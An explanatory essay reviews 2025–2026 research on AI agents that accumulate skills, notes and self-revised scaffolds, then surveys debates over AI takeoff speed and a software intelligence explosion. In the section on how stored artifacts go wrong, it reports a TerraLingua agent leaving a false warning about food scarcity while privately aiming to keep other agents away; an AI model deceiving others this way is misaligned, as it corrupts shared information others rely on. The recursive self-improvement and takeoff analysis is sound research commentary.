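Voyager, a 2023 agent that played the video game Minecraft, is the standard early example of an AI system accumulating useful artifacts without retraining. It wrote short programs for tasks in the game, kept the ones that worked, and called them from later programs. *Harness Learning Enables Generalizable Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes this as accumulating "reusable executable skills". These skills can build on each other, because a program for making an iron tool can reuse an earlier program for finding iron. In Minecraft, an agent can tell immediately whether a program worked, which is rarely possible in office work.

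Agents now often store skills as folders of written instructions, sometimes with scripts and examples. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested such skills on 87 tasks in fields such as finance, cybersecurity and natural science, using 18 combinations of model and scaffold. Skills written by people raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The researchers rejected skills that gave away a task's solution, so the agents weren't copying answers. The gain was 28.8 percentage points in natural science, 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics. The researchers suggest that skills help most with specialised procedures that are rare in training data.

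Three of the agents also wrote their own skills before solving the tasks. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, compared with having no skills.

| Agent | Skills written by people | Skills written by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | +18.2 | −8.1 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | +19.7 | −11.3 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | +24.8 | −11.5 |

Sometimes agents never found the skills they had written, or writing them took effort the agents needed for the task. In other cases, agents confidently wrote skills that were wrong. They wrote the skills before attempting the tasks, so they had no failed attempts to reveal the mistakes.

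Repeated revision seems to fix much of this. On the same benchmark, *Skill∞* (2026) reports success rates of 45.5% without skills, 42.9% with skills that an agent wrote for itself, 56.4% with skills written by people, and 60.7% with skills that an automatic method had improved over repeated rounds. Models can therefore produce useful skills when something corrects their first drafts. But the method builds a skill for each task, so the result is better evidence of improvement on a single task than of a skill library that makes later tasks easier.

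### Agents that rewrite their own scaffold

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impractical for real software, so the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) tests each change instead.

1. The system keeps an archive of coding agents.
2. It selects one of them as a parent.
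3. The parent modifies its own code to produce a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent, then either adds it to the archive or discards it.

Because older agents stay in the archive, a version that looks unpromising can still become the ancestor of a good one. But people designed the process that lets improvements accumulate, and the agents can't change how it selects parents or manages the archive.

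In *Continual Harness*, Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied self-revision to Pokémon games. The agent starts with an image of the screen, a text map of the nearby area and the game's buttons. At regular intervals, the same model that plays the game reviews recent play for failures, such as walking in circles. It then edits the agent's instructions, helper agents, skills and memory, and the game continues from the same point.

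With the strongest Gemini model tested, the self-revising agent reached all 31 milestones in part of Pokémon Emerald at a median cost of $130. The same model in a minimal scaffold reached 98% of them for $215. The accumulated artifacts made the agent about 40% cheaper but hardly more capable. Its navigation programs improved early, from routes nearly 50% worse than the best possible route to routes within 10% of it, and then levelled off because there was little left to gain.

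The weakest Gemini model reached 20% of the milestones in the minimal scaffold, but 13% or less when it revised its own scaffold. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a similar contrast for Live-SWE-agent, which writes new tools while it works on a programming task. Live-SWE-agent solved 77.4% of SWE-bench Verified with Gemini 3 Pro, but GPT-5-Nano's performance fell by 68.2% in relative terms when it tried to improve its own scaffold. Self-revision seems to do harm when a model's ability is below some minimum level. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) distinguishes the ability to write a useful update from the ability to benefit from one, so a weak model might still gain from a scaffold that a stronger model had revised.

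The results of the fairest test so far are much less favourable. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on 89 command-line tasks, allowing each method five attempts per task. The table shows average success rates for three models. In the last column, the agents could see test results, and a task counts as solved if any of the five attempts passed.

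| Method | No test results | Test results available |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, for comparison | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Repeatedly revising the solution | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Repeatedly revising one scaffold for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Revising a separate scaffold for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Revising the scaffold never beat the best of the simpler methods. Wang and colleagues also had agents revise a scaffold on 45 tasks, used another 10 to choose the best version, and tested it on 34 new tasks. The revisions did not improve the average success rate on the new tasks, which was 63.2% with either scaffold.

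Unfamiliar games gave the opposite result. On ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed scaffold, 59.3 when it could build up a memory, and 77.5 when it could also write skills and tools. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 21.1, 25.9 and 38.2 in the same three setups. All versions had the same limit of 2,000 actions per game, so extra moves can't explain the gains. The agents wrote tools such as programs for comparing successive screens and marking routes.

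A plausible reason for the difference is that a command line and a simple loop already suffice for most command-line tasks, while the games require knowledge that no model starts with. The games also provide constant feedback. But each agent improved its scaffold for a single game, and Wang and colleagues didn't test whether an agent's tools would help in another game.

### Improvement within long runs

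*EdgeBench* (2026), by ByteDance's Seed team, tests agents on much longer tasks. Its 134 tasks include scientific analysis, software engineering and formal mathematics, and take human experts an average of 57 hours. Agents work for at least 12 hours, keep their files throughout, and can submit work to be scored by hidden tests.

To separate learning from luck, the researchers ran Claude Opus 4.8 for 12 hours on each of 17 tasks, once continuously and once as six two-hour runs that each started from nothing. The continuous run averaged 43.0 points, while the best of the six short runs averaged 36.1. Keeping earlier work and feedback therefore raised the score by about 7 points over repeated attempts, which is good evidence that experience accumulated within a task.

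One of these runs shows what accumulation can look like. A GPT-5.5 agent had to recreate the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. Only 27 of its 224 submissions noticeably improved its best score, which rose from 42.8 to 67.0. Near the end, the agent kept the parts that worked and repaired only the remaining errors, so a failed experiment didn't erase its earlier progress.

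The gains shrink with time, though. Opus's average score on all 134 tasks was 39.0 after two hours, 45.7 after four and 51.3 after twelve, and the last two hours added only 0.4 points. The average scores closely follow the curve

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β),

where S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time needed to reach half of it, and β controls how steeply scores rise. With a t_mid of one hour and a β of 1, for example, an agent reaches 50% of its ceiling after one hour, 67% after two, 80% after four and 89% after eight. Each doubling of the time adds less than the one before.

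The researchers explain the shape by treating a task as a network of partial results that help to unlock each other. If x is the fraction already unlocked, progress for each proportional increase in time is

dx / d(log t) = βx(1 − x).

Progress is slow at first because there is little to build on (x is small), and slow at the end because little remains to unlock (1 − x is small). Here, progress builds on earlier progress within a task of fixed size. EdgeBench starts every task without artifacts from the others, so it doesn't test whether a frozen model would level off if finished work kept opening up new tasks. The curve also records the best score so far, so it can't fall even when an agent's current work gets worse.

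Opus benefited from a larger context window even when it could save files. With a window of 1 million tokens instead of 200,000, it scored 5.8 points higher after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve.

Newer models also learned faster from the same amount of experience. On 18 tasks where the two models' first attempts scored about the same, GPT-5.5 gained roughly eight times as much in two hours as GPT-5-Codex, released about seven months earlier. Both ran in Codex, so most of the difference probably came from the models. So what a model can accumulate without retraining depends heavily on how good it already is.

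### Carrying improvements to other tasks and models

Several projects report improving a scaffold over repeated rounds without retraining the model, but they ran too few rounds to show sustained growth. *MemoHarness* (2026) ran ten, and the final scaffold beat the original on every benchmark, although scores on two of them had peaked by the fourth round. *Self-Harness* (2026), which uses a rule to reject harmful changes, reports gains for all nine combinations of model and benchmark, but agents could edit only certain parts of the scaffold. In *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026), gains lasted longer when the system also updated the criteria it used to find an agent's weaknesses, but the experiment stopped after a fixed number of rounds.

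Improvements transfer best to similar work. *Pistis Technical Report* (2026) describes a scaffold for searching text and images that also raised scores on three other benchmarks without further changes, but all three involved the same kind of search. *MemoHarness* reports "positive but selective transfer", strongest from long tasks that use many tools.

Artifacts improved with one model can make another perform worse. In *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a scaffold that had improved while running Claude Opus scored 68.41 with Gemini, below the original scaffold's 73.89. AI agents face this problem whenever their model changes. The paper's remedy is to record each problem, the attempted fix and the outcome so that the new model can adapt the scaffold to itself.

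Karten and colleagues tested inheritance more directly by starting new games with the instructions, skills, helpers and memories from an earlier run. In Pokémon Emerald, the new agents used the inherited material almost exclusively and did about as well as agents that started from scratch. The paper gives conflicting accounts of Pokémon Red. In the main text, Karten and colleagues report that agents that kept revising their inheritance were more efficient at every milestone. In an appendix, they report that these agents replaced the inherited helpers with untested new ones and then fell behind even the minimal scaffold. Only 6.4% of the agents' calls to helpers went to inherited ones. The Red experiment is therefore weak evidence for inheritance, though it suggests that agents may abandon useful artifacts for no good reason.

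### Shared notes in a population of agents

Artifacts could matter more when many agents read and extend them. In *Into the mist*, Clark describes Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as "a giant, shared, read/write scratchpad" that could influence newly arriving agents. Clark offers no measurements, but *TerraLingua* (2026) tests the idea in a simulated world.

Each simulation starts with 20 agents, all running the same 32-billion-parameter model with different personality settings. They search for food, reproduce and die after at most 100 steps. They can also leave notes that outlast them, which other agents can read, edit or destroy. In the standard version, an agent receives only the latest step of its history and a short summary it wrote for itself. The table compares this version with two variations, with results averaged over five runs of each.

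| Version | Steps before the population died out or the run ended | Notes per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,671 | 5.31 |
| Agents can't see existing notes | 2,251 | 3.29 |
| Agents see 20 steps of history instead of one | 755 | 2.84 |

Agents built on earlier notes when they could see them. The longest chain of notes, each derived from an earlier one, averaged 175 links in the standard version, but chains stayed short when agents could not see existing notes. Division of labour and collective memory were also weakest in that condition.

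Longer individual memory reduced cultural development. There were fewer notes per agent, and populations lasted less than half as long. The researchers attribute this to the burden of processing a longer history. Agents that remember more may also have less need to write things down, but that wouldn't explain why they died out sooner. The agents used a fairly small model, and a stronger one might handle 20 steps of history easily, so the result doesn't establish a general rule about memory.

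In TerraLingua, the agents' notes accumulated but didn't clearly become more useful. Populations that couldn't see the notes survived longest. A language model scored most notes as having no novelty, and gave the top score to "Hello, I'm alive!" because it was among the first. Long chains of notes show that agents elaborated on earlier ones, but cumulative improvement also requires keeping the changes that work better, and nothing in TerraLingua tested the notes for that.

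### Machine-checked proofs and factoring records

A computer can check a mathematical proof if its author writes every step in a formal language. A program then confirms that each step follows from earlier ones. Later agents can use the proved result without checking it again or even understanding its proof. This almost completely solves the problem of passing results on accurately.

In 2026, agents completed two large computer-checked proofs under these conditions. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* describes the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents wrote in 11 days under one researcher's direction. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. Dozens of agents,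 directed by the company's staff, completed it in 24 days.

Both projects took their main ideas from existing human proofs. The human proof of the classification alone is about 15,000 pages long. The agents had to translate these arguments into formal steps, fill gaps and correct mistakes. Axiom Math's agents also improved the published work by exposing errors, most of them minor.

It is harder to say how much the agents relied on existing formal libraries, which contain definitions and theorems that people have already translated. The time each project took doesn't show this. One could trace every result that the final proof depends on and count how many the agents imported and how many they wrote. The count could still mislead, since a single imported theorem might replace months of work.

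A controlled experiment would give the same agents equal time and computation with both the human proof and the library, with only the proof, with only the library, and with neither. Even with neither, the agents would still have a lot of mathematics that the model learned in training. Researchers could reduce that problem by choosing a theorem that people proved after the model's training data ended.

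Experiments on accumulated artifacts would also need to vary the model. EdgeBench compares models on 13 formal mathematics tasks. After 12 hours with the same starting materials, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 14.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 55.0. The scaffolds were similar, though Opus had a larger context window. Inherited mathematics may be necessary for the new proofs, but a weaker model achieves much less with it.

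In the factoring records, agents reused code more directly. RSA challenge numbers are products of two large primes, and factoring one means finding those primes. The public record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), Eric Lu of Cognition reached 862 bits on September 3 with the company's agent Devin, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits on September 19 with Claude. The agents adapted open-source software to run on graphics chips and used otherwise idle machines.

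The inherited software, the agents' changes and the hardware all contributed to the records, so the records don't measure how much the agents improved the software. By the standard running-time formula for the number field sieve, the best known general factoring method, factoring an 896-bit number takes roughly six to seven times as much computation as factoring an 829-bit one.

Researchers could run a control experiment on smaller numbers, which would take less computing. They could use the same hardware budget to time the original software, the agents' version, and a program that the same agents had written from published descriptions without seeing any existing code. They could also ask human programmers to adapt the original software. The second record would be evidence that agents' improvements accumulate if its software built on the improvements behind the first. If both agents separately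 adapted the same older programs, the records show only that two agents could build on good existing software.

### How stored artifacts go wrong

A stored mistake can do more damage than an ordinary one because the agent keeps returning to it. In an earlier Pokémon run that Karten and colleagues describe, an agent wrote a tool for choosing a destination from a menu and saved a note telling itself to trust the tool's output. It then called the tool for a destination that wasn't on the menu, and because the call was in the wrong format, the tool never ran. The agent repeated the faulty request 842 times and was stuck for 1,003 turns, or about three and a half hours.

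Shared memory also passes on deliberate falsehoods, because accurate copying preserves a note whether or not it is true. One TerraLingua agent left a note warning that food was scarce in the south, but wrote in its private reasoning that it wanted to keep others away.

Notes can become outdated, as in Gu's example of a note about where to find a piece of code. *Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning* (2026) presents a method for revising old lessons according to whether they help on later tasks. *Prime Agent* (2026) describes a scaffold that keeps earlier versions of its notes and skills, so that an agent can undo a bad change. Neither method guarantees that an update for a new task won't hurt performance on earlier ones. *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) therefore argues for measuring whether earlier gains survive each update, which most research on self-improving scaffolds doesn't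 do.

Clutter is a different problem, because a large collection can be hard to use even when every item in it is correct. Karten and colleagues found that agents never used most of the skills they had written and rarely consulted most of their memories. *SkillJuror* (2026) cites research in which agents with large libraries failed not only because the library took up space in the prompt but also because they chose the wrong skill. Individual skills can also be too long. According to *SoK* (2026), moderately detailed skills raised success by 18.8 points in an earlier version of SkillsBench, while exhaustive ones lowered it by 2.9. An agent that only adds to its library may eventually do worse than one that also deletes from it.

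Accumulation can also slow down because everyone produces similar things. Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) study this in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* by extending Henrich's model of Tasmania to people who use AI. They assume that AI help reduces both the copying loss, a, and the spread of results, b. In their main example, using AI for advice reduces the loss by 20% and the spread by 5%, while letting AI do most of the work reduces both by 50%.

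The table applies these reductions to the earlier example of 1,000 learners with a = 7 and b = 1.

| Use of AI | Average learner compared with the expert | Change in average skill per generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | −6.42 | +0.48 |
| For advice | −5.05 | +1.51 |
| To do most of the work | −3.21 | +0.24 |

In Zhong and colleagues' simulation, letting AI do the work brings the average learner closest to the expert, so individuals have a reason to choose it. But it also produces fewer exceptional results for the next generation to copy, so skill grows more slowly than it would with no AI at all. After 18 generations, the group that uses AI for advice overtakes the group that lets AI do the work. Zhong and colleagues assumed the size of the reductions in variety, so the model shows how a loss of variety could slow progress but doesn't estimate by how much.

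Agents running the same frozen model might also have this problem, because they are likely to suggest similar changes to a shared scaffold. Wang and colleagues saw a possible sign of it in long games, where the model revising the scaffold sometimes kept pushing the agent along one path and neglected the alternatives. One defence is the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive, which lets the system return to an older design and develop it differently.

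## What each view implies for the speed of AI takeoff

Agents that improve their own tools and notes don't have to wait for anyone to train a new model, so capability built on accumulation may grow quickly. Several defenders of the artifact view assume it must grow slowly. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Hanson's picture of gradual progress, in which each invention builds on the last, from gears to the steam engine to the railway. But people made and spread those inventions at human speed, and software agents can work much faster.

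"Slow" also has an unusual meaning in this debate. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a full four years before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% now. Even a slow takeoff by this definition would transform the economy within a few years.

### The jump from chimpanzees to humans

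One argument for a fast takeoff comes from human evolution.

1. Humans became far more capable than chimpanzees within a few million years of the two lineages separating, which is very fast by the standards of earlier evolution.
2. Natural selection can make only a limited number of genetic changes in that time, so fairly small changes to the brain must have led to an enormous gain in ability.
3. AI developers might come across a similar change, and they could apply it in months.

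Christiano replies that evolution was hardly selecting for the abilities that set humans apart. Chimpanzees face tasks that have little to do with technology, science or culture. An individual that passes on knowledge gains little, because most of the benefit goes to others. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture could therefore have gone unused for millions of years. But AI developers always select for usefulness. They would adopt such changes when they found them, so progress should be smoother.

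Yudkowsky, who defends the argument from evolution, answers that evolution didn't select human ancestors for their ability to build nuclear power plants either. Brains that evolved for tasks such as chipping handaxes turned out to be general enough for nuclear physics. This is a good reason to think small design changes can sometimes extend a mind's abilities to many fields at once, but it doesn't show that AI developers would overlook such a change for long.

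In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo divides Christiano's reply into two claims. He gives roughly 50% to the claim that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and roughly 30% to the claim that developers will continually pursue every simple and powerful change to their AIs. If the two claims are independent, the chance that both are true is about 15%.

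A commenter asked why Ngo had then moved only slightly towards expecting a fast takeoff. Ngo answered that they were already discussing an objection to an objection to one piece of support for the original claim, so there was a high risk that the discussion had left out most of what matters.

Ngo doubts the first claim because he is unsure why other species lack advanced culture. He gives a 45% probability to Christiano's explanation, that evolution didn't select for it. He gives 40% to the possibility that culture isn't very useful until an animal's other abilities are good enough, and 15% to the possibility that cultural skills are too complex for other species to acquire. If usefulness rises sharply at some level of ability, selecting for usefulness won't make progress smooth.

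Current agents show a threshold of this kind. Revising its own scaffold hurt the weakest Gemini model at Pokémon and helped the strongest, so developers who cared only about usefulness would have had little reason to use self-revision with the first model and good reason to use it with the second. But the gain was mainly lower cost, which is not comparable to the difference between chimpanzees and humans.

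Ngo has two doubts about the second claim. First, AI researchers could miss an important idea because they still understand little about what happens inside a trained network. They have done so before, largely dismissing neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised early versions in the book *Perceptrons*. Second, researchers may train AIs on whatever is easiest to measure, and so select for something other than usefulness, much as evolution did.

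A late discovery could also cause a larger jump in capability. If ideas and compute are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable, an idea has a greater effect when developers find it after years of growth in compute. The transformer fits this pattern because its advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. If researchers had discovered it ten years later, they could have immediately trained it with far more compute.

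### Whether AI has an untapped reserve

Quintin Pope argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that culture explains the human jump in capability. Animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly all of that learning is lost when they die, and evolution retains only a small genetic change from each generation. Culture allowed people to pass on some of what they had learned, so later generations could build on knowledge that would otherwise have been lost.

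Pope assumes that a brain makes two learning steps a second and that a generation lasts 20 years. One person then makes

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion

learning steps, which Pope gives as about 1.2 billion. Evolution makes one step in the same time. If only one ten-thousandth of what people learn enters the shared culture, that is still about 120,000 steps for each step of evolution. Pope concludes that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes.

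None of these inputs is a measurement, but the general conclusion doesn't depend on their exact values. Even if only one millionth of the learning survived, culture would still be about 1,200 times faster than evolution. The assumption that one step of learning is worth at least as much as one step of evolution is less secure, because a change in genes can affect everything an animal later learns.

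Pope argues that AI has no comparable reserve. Developers put most of their compute into one large training run, rather than training billions of models, deleting them and keeping only a small change to the next design. Pope doubts that OpenAI used as much compute to tune GPT-4's design and training as it used in the final run, so recovering that compute could add little. On this account, the human jump had a cause that AI development lacks, and forecasters should stop using the jump as evidence about AI takeoff.

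This argument is about training, but agents also lose what they worked out in a session if they don't save it. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher who criticises Pope's account, similarly notes that GPT-4 loses a new idea someone has explained to it when they open a new chat, whereas a person would remember it. Kulveit considers this way of learning obviously inefficient compared with what is possible.

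Better memory, shared skills and training on agents' records could recover some of this lost learning. On EdgeBench, keeping earlier work helped, but the gain was far short of a 100,000-fold speed-up. That result may understate how much learning could be recovered, because current agents are poor at using what they save.

Kulveit also doubts the evolutionary part of Pope's account. Animals can pass on information without genes, for example by teaching, by imitation or by changing their surroundings, as beavers do by building dams. In two areas of the monkey brain, about 10% of neurons respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it. Kulveit takes this as a sign that evolution had already selected strongly for imitation. If large gains had been available to any species that could pass on learning, it is odd that monkeys did not make them.

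Kulveit proposes an alternative, that culture became a second evolutionary process. Ideas began to spread, vary and compete across many brains, somewhat as an infection spreads once each case causes more than one new case on average. Kulveit imagines a world in which an ancestor gains a magic spell by repeating one exact 128-bit string. The ancestor's brain could easily hold and pass on 128 bits, so only the string was missing. If something like this happened in human history, adding a small missing ingredient could cause a sudden change in AI too.

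One commenter objected that, without symbolic language, none of the animal channels could carry much general knowledge. Kulveit replied that language is the kind of invention that might arrive suddenly and make many others possible. Kulveit claims only that nobody understands what happened well enough to rule out a similar jump. This is a strong objection to Pope's advice to ignore evolution altogether, but it gives no reason to be confident that a jump will happen.

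Pope still thinks a fast takeoff is possible by two other routes, in which AIs do AI research or seek out new training data that gives them useful abilities. He expects either route to be less abrupt than the human jump, because neither would suddenly start a process many times faster than anything before it. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that both routes are very similar to culture, because people also worked out how to teach each other and created material to teach with.

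Like human culture, AI research builds on accumulated artifacts, but it can also change the model that does the next round of research. The feedback view therefore allows a loop that people never had, since they changed technology enormously in the last 10,000 years without redesigning the brain.

*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* describes another way to compare the two cases, suggested by Steven Byrnes. Byrnes imagines a designer who sets up the first humans and then stays away for 100,000 years. The comparison then depends on how long a learning process runs without close supervision. Agents that spent weeks revising their own tools and notes between human checks would be closer to the human case than a training run that developers watch throughout.

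### A simple model of accumulation

The comparison with evolution can't say how fast AI would improve once it started building on its own work. A simple equation at least shows what the answer depends on. Let S be the stock of useful artifacts, and suppose it grows at the speed

dS/dt = k × S^p.

The constant k sets the overall pace, and the exponent p sets how strongly existing artifacts help produce new ones. Dividing both sides by S gives the proportional growth rate, k × S^(p−1). If p is 1, this rate is constant and growth is exponential. A 32-fold rise in S multiplies the rate by 32^(p−1), which halves it if p is 0.8 and doubles it if p is 1.2.

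The table assumes that S starts out growing at a rate that would double it every year if the rate stayed constant.

| Value of p | Time for S to grow 32-fold | 1,024-fold | 32,768-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7.2 years | 21.6 years | 50.5 years |
| 1.0 | 5.0 years | 10.0 years | 15.0 years |
| 1.2 | 3.6 years | 5.4 years | 6.3 years |

These figures are only illustrative because nobody has measured p for AI artifacts. The value of p also depends on the unit used for S, and there is no agreed unit. For example, if usefulness rises with the square of the number of artifacts, a p of 1.2 for the number becomes 1.1 for usefulness. Changing units this way affects the size of p, but not whether it is above or below 1.

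With p at 1.2, the equation makes S infinite after 7.2 years. That can't happen, so p would have to fall at some point. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) gives the example of world population, which grew so fast for much of the twentieth century that a 1960 model predicted it would be infinite by 2026. Forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion. So a p above 1 in past data doesn't guarantee that p will stay above 1.

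Research on how ideas become harder to find gives some evidence about p. A standard equation, which Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies to AI, includes the amount of research effort, R. With S now as the level of technology, it is

dS/dt = δ × R^λ × S^(1−β).

Here δ is a constant and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The exponent λ is less than 1 if people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. When research effort is fixed, p = 1 − β, so p is below 1 whenever ideas are getting harder to find.

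Thorstad gives several examples of this. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research, but in the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Research productivity in chips fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, and companies kept Moore's law going only by spending far more on research.

The chip figures allow a rough estimate of β. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 gives about a 3-million-fold increase. If growth per unit of research fell 18-fold over that increase, and λ is 1, then β is about 0.19. With a fixed amount of research, p would have been about 0.81, almost the same as in the slower example above.

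However, that is the value of p when people do the research. If the technology did its own research, and each doubling of S also doubled R, p would rise by 1 to about 1.81. So the evidence that ideas get harder to find is compatible with both slowing growth and rapid acceleration. Thorstad is right that falling research productivity pushes against an intelligence explosion, but this doesn't show whether that effect is stronger than the feedback from the technology doing its own research.

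We can't yet estimate p from experiments with AI artifacts. Progress slowed on EdgeBench, but its tasks have a fixed size, so the slowdown doesn't determine p. We can't isolate p from the human record either, because population and technology grew together.

### When software research feeds on itself

The key quantity for a software intelligence explosion is the returns to research. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) define this as the number of times software efficiency doubles when research input doubles. The returns are 1 if efficiency doubles and 2 if it quadruples.

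The loop speeds up only if returns to research are above 1. With returns of 1.2, doubling the total research done so far makes AI about 2.3 times as efficient. The same computers can then do 2.3 times as much research, while the next doubling requires only twice as much. With returns of 0.8, efficiency rises only 1.7-fold, which is too little for the next doubling to happen as quickly. The loop therefore slows down, though AI may still improve a great deal before it does.

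Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. The table uses estimates that Tadepalli collected. The last two columns convert these estimates to the simple model, with S as software efficiency, by assuming that AIs do all the research and don't duplicate each other's work. Under these assumptions, p is 2 − 1/r, where r is the returns to research.

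| Field | Returns to research (range) | Implied p | Growth rate after a 32-fold rise in S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 (0.53–1.12) | 0.80 | Half the original rate |
| AI efficiency, from Tadepalli | 1.07 (0.45–2.52) | 1.07 | 1.25 times the original |
| Computer vision, from Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 (0.73–2.09) | 1.21 | Twice the original |
| Language models, from Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 (1.07–3.21) | 1.47 | 5 times the original |

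The illustrative values of 0.8 and 1.2 are thus close to published estimates for two fields. Duplicated work would bring every p closer to 1, but none would cross it. Three of the four ranges include returns above and below 1, so the evidence doesn't settle whether growth would speed up or slow down.

Ho and Whitfill also distrust the data behind such estimates, including their own. Studies of language models leave out research from other fields that later helped language models, and studies of a few companies leave out academic research. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so counting it would lower the estimated growth in total research and raise the estimated returns.

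Tadepalli objects to a more basic assumption in most models of an intelligence explosion, that many copies of a weak AI are equivalent to a better one. The same logic implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, the amount of research AI can do with a given amount of compute, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. An intelligence explosion needs both to improve fast enough.

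Suppose AI can do half of all research tasks, people must do the rest, and compute is so plentiful that it doesn't limit AI's half. With Tadepalli's central assumption about how well tasks substitute for each other, research could be at most 5.9 times as productive as with people alone. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the limit would be about 370 times. If tasks couldn't substitute for each other at all, the limits would be 2 times and 10 times. Thorstad also gives a limit of 10 times for a process in which nine-tenths of the steps become faster and the rest don't.

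If new tools only make a frozen model cheaper or better at tasks it can already do, progress eventually stalls on the tasks people still have to do. For an explosion without retraining, artifacts would have to keep extending what the model can do. The evidence is mixed. Accumulated artifacts mainly saved money in Pokémon, but they made agents much more successful at the ARC-AGI-3 games.

Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns by dividing growth in efficiency by growth in research staff. Efficiency grows at a continuous annual rate of 0.92 and research staff at 0.86, which gives a ratio of 1.07. For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's measure of the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate. This length has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to better software. Tadepalli also makes an assumption about how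 research work divides into short and long tasks, which implies that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that remains for people. The resulting capability returns are 3.45.

Both central estimates are above 1, but the one for efficiency is only slightly above. Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of plausible inputs, and 49% of them led to an explosion. That figure depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose, so it isn't the probability of an explosion. The more reliable finding is that efficiency was the weaker condition in 80% of the draws. The share of draws that led to an explosion rose from 0% in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

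The inputs also come from a period when people did most of the research. In Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark argues that AI systems are on the way to doing AI research from start to finish. If that happens, research effort could grow much faster than research staff ever did, and relationships estimated from past data might not hold.

### Compute as a bottleneck

Tadepalli's model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers. Those researchers would also need compute for experiments and for training the next AI model, and Tadepalli's model doesn't account for whether either need would slow their work.

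Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two-thirds of AI research output depends on compute for experiments and one-third on labour. If compute is fixed and only labour grows, the effective returns fall to a third of their earlier value. Their central estimate for language models would drop from 1.89 to 0.63, well below the threshold.

Extra labour helps more when it can easily replace the other inputs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests a larger role for labour in research generally, with an exponent of 0.7 for cognitive work and 0.3 for physical work and equipment. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* illustrates a stricter limit, under which research can never run more than about 32 times faster without more compute. The table shows how much research speeds up in each case when only AI labour increases.

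| Assumption | 1,000 times as much labour | 1 million times as much labour |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent of 0.7 for labour | 126 times | About 16,000 times |
| Exponent of one-third for labour | 10 times | 100 times |
| Limit of 32 times | 10 times | 24 times |

The last two assumptions give the same answer at first and differ only after an enormous increase in labour. Data from ordinary research, where the number of researchers changes gradually, may therefore not show which is right. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, found that compute and researchers were strong substitutes in one version of their model but strong complements in another, which accounts for the need for experiments at the scale of leading models. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each group discovers.

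Training compute may be a separate bottleneck, because many of the best algorithms help more at larger scale. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, language models became 21,400 times more efficient between 2017 and 2025 as training runs grew. If training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations, the same algorithms would have brought only a 155-fold gain. Efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, and nearly all of the gain would have come from the transformer.

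Epoch AI points out that models of an intelligence explosion credit research effort with gains that depended partly on larger training runs. These models may therefore overstate the returns to research. On the other hand, many older estimates assume that software becomes three times as efficient each year. If the true figure is ten times, the estimated returns would roughly double. Nobody knows which of these opposing corrections is larger.

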